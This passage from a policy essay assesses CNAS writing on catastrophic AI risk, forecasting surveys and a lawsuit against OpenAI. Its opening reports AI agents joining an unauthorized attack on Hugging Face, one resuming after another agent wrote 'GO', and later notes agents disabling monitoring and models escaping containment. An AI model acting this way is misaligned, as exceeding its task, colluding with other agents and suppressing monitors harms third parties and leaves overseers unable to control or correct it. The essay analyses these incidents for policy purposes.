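METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The investigators saw mixed behavior. Some agents called the attack unethical and left. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another refused to allow it without explicit consent. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, often after recognizing that it was outside their task. The agents' scruples were a weak safeguard. One agent stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO".

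The incident happened under unusual conditions. The models had weakened safeguards and instructions to hack, and 93 percent of the problems discussed on the board during the attack came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. These conditions are a good reason not to expect the same behavior from an office assistant, but they are less reassuring about AI laboratories, which have to test the hacking skills of each new model and learn most when the safeguards are off. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

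Warnings can also prompt changes that lower the risk they reveal. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. When a severe alert goes off, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the monitoring stays on. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

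### The states take OpenAI to court

State officials went further than federal ones. In August a coalition of attorneys general demanded an explanation from OpenAI, and on August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Bonta argues that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting the public at risk and making the company a "public nuisance" under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Staff saw agents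 on a message board in May, which may become important to that claim.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other companies did disclose escapes that summer, but those escapes don't explain why OpenAI left its monitors off.

The lawsuit could reveal some of what METR was not allowed to examine, since a court can order a company to hand over records. It could also make companies more secretive. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure about disabled monitoring, which gives lawyers at other laboratories a reason to advise silence. The liability protection that Egan and her colleagues proposed for companies that cooperate with a review board would weaken that reason.

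## How likely CNAS judged these events, and how the judgments have held up

The July incident gave people good reason to raise their estimate of how likely a loss of control is, but CNAS had not published an estimate of its own. CNAS writes that AI could or might cause a catastrophe, and supports this with very different kinds of evidence.

### What the CNAS authors rely on

The reports draw on analogies with past accidents, measurements of what AI can do, expert testimony, and assumptions made for the sake of argument. Most combine at least two of these.

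Drexel and Withers rely mainly on analogy in *Catalyzing Crisis*, as do Horowitz and Scharre when they compare autonomous weapons to trading programs. A past accident can show that a mechanism is real. The flash crash of 2010, for example, showed that programs can cause a collapse together even when each follows sensible rules. But a case study of a crash would look the same whether such crashes happened once in a hundred trading days or once in ten thousand, so it is little help in estimating their frequency unless someone also counts the days on which similar programs ran without trouble.

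Measured capabilities are more direct evidence of the hazard. Egan and colleagues report that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes, while two and a half years later GPT-5 could complete tasks that take two hours and 17 minutes. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from 36 percent to 85 percent on a test of PhD-level questions. Such figures are the best evidence that a particular obstacle is disappearing, and anyone can repeat the tests when the next model comes out. But they measure only capability, and a catastrophe also requires an attacker or a failure, and defenders who don't stop it in time.

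Expert testimony can show that informed people take a danger seriously, and sometimes the experts have seen evidence that others can't, such as classified records. But it is hard to hold them to what they say. In 2023, Dario Amodei warned senators of a "substantial risk" involving AI and biological attacks over the next two to three years. That period ended in July 2026, and nobody can say whether he was right, because there can be a substantial risk even if nothing happens.

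Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* is the clearest example of a paper that assumes its scenario, so its description of a world with AGI is not evidence that AGI is coming. However, its introduction on the CNAS website also lists helping policymakers forecast as one of its purposes.

### What a missing number costs

In the summary and introduction that CNAS published in 2024, Drexel and Withers write that AI may pose "very real catastrophic risks" in the years ahead, "some perhaps soon", but they give no numerical probability. Egan and colleagues give none in their opening chapters either, and they acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about the scenarios. Stokes makes no forecast, and *Off Target* gives no probability for its chain of failures. In a description of the 2024 biology report, CNAS is even more guarded, referring to capabilities that "might, in theory" help advanced actors.

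This is a problem for an official who has to divide a budget. Suppose two hazards would each kill a million people, but the first has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year and the second a 0.01 percent chance. The expected deaths are 10,000 a year from the first and 100 from the second. The statement that each "could" happen is true, but it gives the official no reason to spend more on the first.

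GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead uses historical cases and expert judgment to turn test results into an estimate of risk. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. GovAI equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

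An official can compare $100 billion with the price of screening DNA orders. The figures also imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people, which a critic can dispute. Someone who thinks 100,000 is more realistic would get 850 additional deaths a year instead of 12,000.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known numerical forecasts of catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict and collects expert forecasts. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made forecasts, explained them and argued with each other over four stages, and those who persuaded others received money.

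According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe here meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a far higher threshold than Drexel and Withers set. The groups disagreed most about AI, with experts giving about a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction and superforecasters 0.38 percent. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups considered biological risks less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons.

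*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters changed their views much over four months of discussion. The choice of experts may explain part of the gap between the two groups. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

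By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* finds that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

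Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The results so far are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow AI progress, but they don't help settle whether the experts are right about extinction.

### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, is closer to the hazards CNAS writes about. In it, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

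If the annual chance *p* stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. That is about 3 percent at 0.3 percent a year, and about 14 percent at 1.5 percent a year. A government that would ignore a 0.3 percent annual chance might act on a 14 percent chance per decade.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Taken literally, this means the experts' estimate should have risen to 1.5 percent.

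However, a second group of forecasters estimated a much lower risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site laboratory trial, after o3's result was public. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent, even though the definition also included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. They expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, and the virologists expected 40 percent. The actual figure was 5.2 percent. After they learned this, the median risk estimate fell to 0.2 percent among the 65 who answered again.

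So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test, then overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. The 1.5 percent estimate was probably based too heavily on the test. Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. The median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7 percent.

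The 2025 study's most useful result for policy is its estimate of how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent with stronger protection against people tricking the models and a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Over ten years, the risk would be about 4 percent with these safeguards, compared with about 12 percent without them. Drexel and Withers recommended better screening in 2024 but didn't estimate its effect, and such an estimate would have strengthened their case.

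### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that closed on June 10, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Respondents estimated the chance of an event much smaller than a global catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the general public 35 percent. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031, which implies roughly a 15 percent chance of one by then.

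The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress was slow and 5 percent if it was rapid. Rapid progress meant AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030.

A panel of 272 AI experts was much gloomier about the near future. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed them in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts saw each other's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. On average, they gave a 21 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. They lowered this to 12 percent for a scenario in which governments and companies took practical steps against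 the risks.

The 21 percent estimate for one category of risk is hard to reconcile with the 15 percent estimate for any AI event that kills 50 people. Some of the gap comes from the method. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The Saeri panel could also count intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated against real events.

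Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 US national security practitioners, the audience CNAS writes for, between April 30 and July 15. Of these, 87 percent had worked in the federal government. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent, so wide a range that respondents may have had different events in mind. About a quarter gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, though most gave less than 5 percent.

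Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and 111 of the 350 people they invited responded, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. The recent surveys also have contributors in common. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute helped write the Tkeshelashvili survey, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili and CNAS's Janet Egan are among the many co-authors of the 272-expert study. Agreement between these surveys is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys would be.

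### Statements that events can check

Some CNAS statements are specific enough to compare with what has happened since. In the table, "overtaken" means a statement no longer holds, even if it was right when written.

| Date and authors | Statement | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, Drexel and Withers | Deep-learning systems do not yet alter existing catastrophic risks in any one field "to a significant degree". | AI agents can break into real systems by themselves. The effect on biological risk is still unclear. | Overtaken |
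| January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre | Even the most advanced AI cannot understand broad guidance. | Models routinely follow loosely worded instructions, though not always consistently. | Overtaken |
| January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre | States will promise human control of nuclear launches mainly when this matches what they already do. | The United States and China made such a promise in November 2024, and neither had to change much. | Borne out |
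| June 2024, Drexel and Withers | AI catastrophes have an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China. | No AI catastrophe has happened anywhere. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved American models. | Undecided |
| September 2025, Withers | Cyberattacks that AI carries out from start to finish are speculative. | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions to do so. | Overtaken |
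| September 2025, Withers | Foreign and open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones. | CAISI put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind. | Borne out |
| November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers | Voluntary information sharing "likely will prove insufficient over time". | Sharing is still voluntary. Officials learned of OpenAI's role in the July attack only after it was over. | Undecided |
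| August 2026, Stokes | AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community. | Specialists still disagree, and little time has passed. | Undecided |

The mark on the 2024 statement is debatable because Drexel and Withers set no threshold for "significant". It is based on AI's current cyber capabilities, since no AI-enabled cyberattack has yet caused a catastrophe. The biological risk is harder to judge. Of the roughly 25 chemical and biological specialists who answered that part of the practitioner survey, a third thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of bioweapons, and 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years.

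Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an August 2026 *WIRED* report that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped containment. One case doesn't show that Chinese laboratories are more dangerous than American ones, but it weakens any suggestion that only American models escape containment.

The statement about voluntary sharing nearly qualifies as "borne out". But the delay in July came mainly from poor monitoring, and the statement would have stronger support if a company had knowingly withheld information about a serious danger.

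All three overtaken statements underestimated AI, as did the tournament participants in 2022. No statement in the table proved too alarmist, but that is weak evidence of good judgment, because CNAS's most alarming claims are also its vaguest, and a claim that something "might, in theory" happen can't be proved wrong. Readers should probably expect new capabilities to arrive sooner than a CNAS report suggests, but the laboratory trial is a reminder that serious harm may take longer to follow.

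### Should a scenario come with a probability?

Intelligence agencies have long known that words such as "could" and "possible" mean different things to different people. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official took the phrase to mean much less than even odds, whereas Kent had meant about 65 percent. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

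US intelligence agencies now follow a directive that ties such words to probability ranges, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. This helps with ordinary political questions but not with rare disasters, because the lowest category, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent. An analyst using the directive would describe a 1.5 percent annual risk of an epidemic as "almost no chance" and would have no word for a 0.3 percent risk. Readers would not learn that one risk was five times the other, a difference that mattered so much over ten years.

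Precise numbers also seem to contain real information. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories, the forecasts became less accurate (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). Numbers also make forecasters accountable. The Forecasting Research Institute could show that its participants had been wrong about AI because they had given probabilities of 2.3 percent and 8.6 percent.

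None of this proves that anyone can tell a 0.3 percent risk from a 0.03 percent one. Friedman's forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they predicted events that happen fairly often, but nobody has had such practice with AI catastrophes. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast of a large outbreak was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates fell about a millionfold. Wording may affect experts less, but it would be rash to assume that it doesn't affect them at all.

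People can also combine published probabilities carelessly. The 272-expert panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause such harm would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. But the risks overlap heavily, since an AI-designed virus would count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading the results this way.

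A precisely worded question can exclude an event it was meant to cover. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

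These are good arguments against giving a single precise figure, but they don't justify saying only that an event "could" happen. An author who thinks the annual chance of a hazard is between 0.1 and 2 percent can say so, identify which step in the scenario causes most of the uncertainty, and name a result that would change the range. Estimates of how much a safeguard would reduce the risk are likely to be more useful than estimates of the total risk. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about epidemics may still judge correctly that screening DNA orders would remove most of the added danger.

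Stokes is the most justified in giving no probability, because a poor forecast would distract from the choices that the report is about. Drexel and Withers are less justified in *Catalyzing Crisis*, because they tell officials which class of danger to put first.

### Hazards that got little room

The outside surveys also cover dangers to which CNAS has given little attention. This comparison is based on the subjects of CNAS's main reports, so it could miss a shorter commentary.

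Disinformation is the clearest gap in the reports' coverage. The practitioners surveyed in 2026 ranked it second among AI's threats to US national security, with 51 percent placing it in their top three. Drexel and Withers mention that AI can degrade public information, and Stokes discusses influence over what people read abroad, but none of the main reports is devoted to the subject. No main report is devoted to finance either, although the 272 experts rated it among the three most vulnerable sectors. Chemical weapons also get little attention, but that is easier to defend because 64 percent of the specialists in the practitioner survey were very or extremely concerned that AI would worsen the misuse of biology, compared with 41 percent for chemistry.

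The most serious omission may be the concentration of power within a country. The 272 experts gave it an 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and only weapons and cyberattacks appeared more often among their top three concerns. In the June 2026 survey, the median expert thought that if AI progressed rapidly, there was about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. CNAS authors write at length about how Beijing could use AI to control people. A full report would also have to consider how an American government or company might do so, which is an awkward subject for researchers whose main readers work in Washington.
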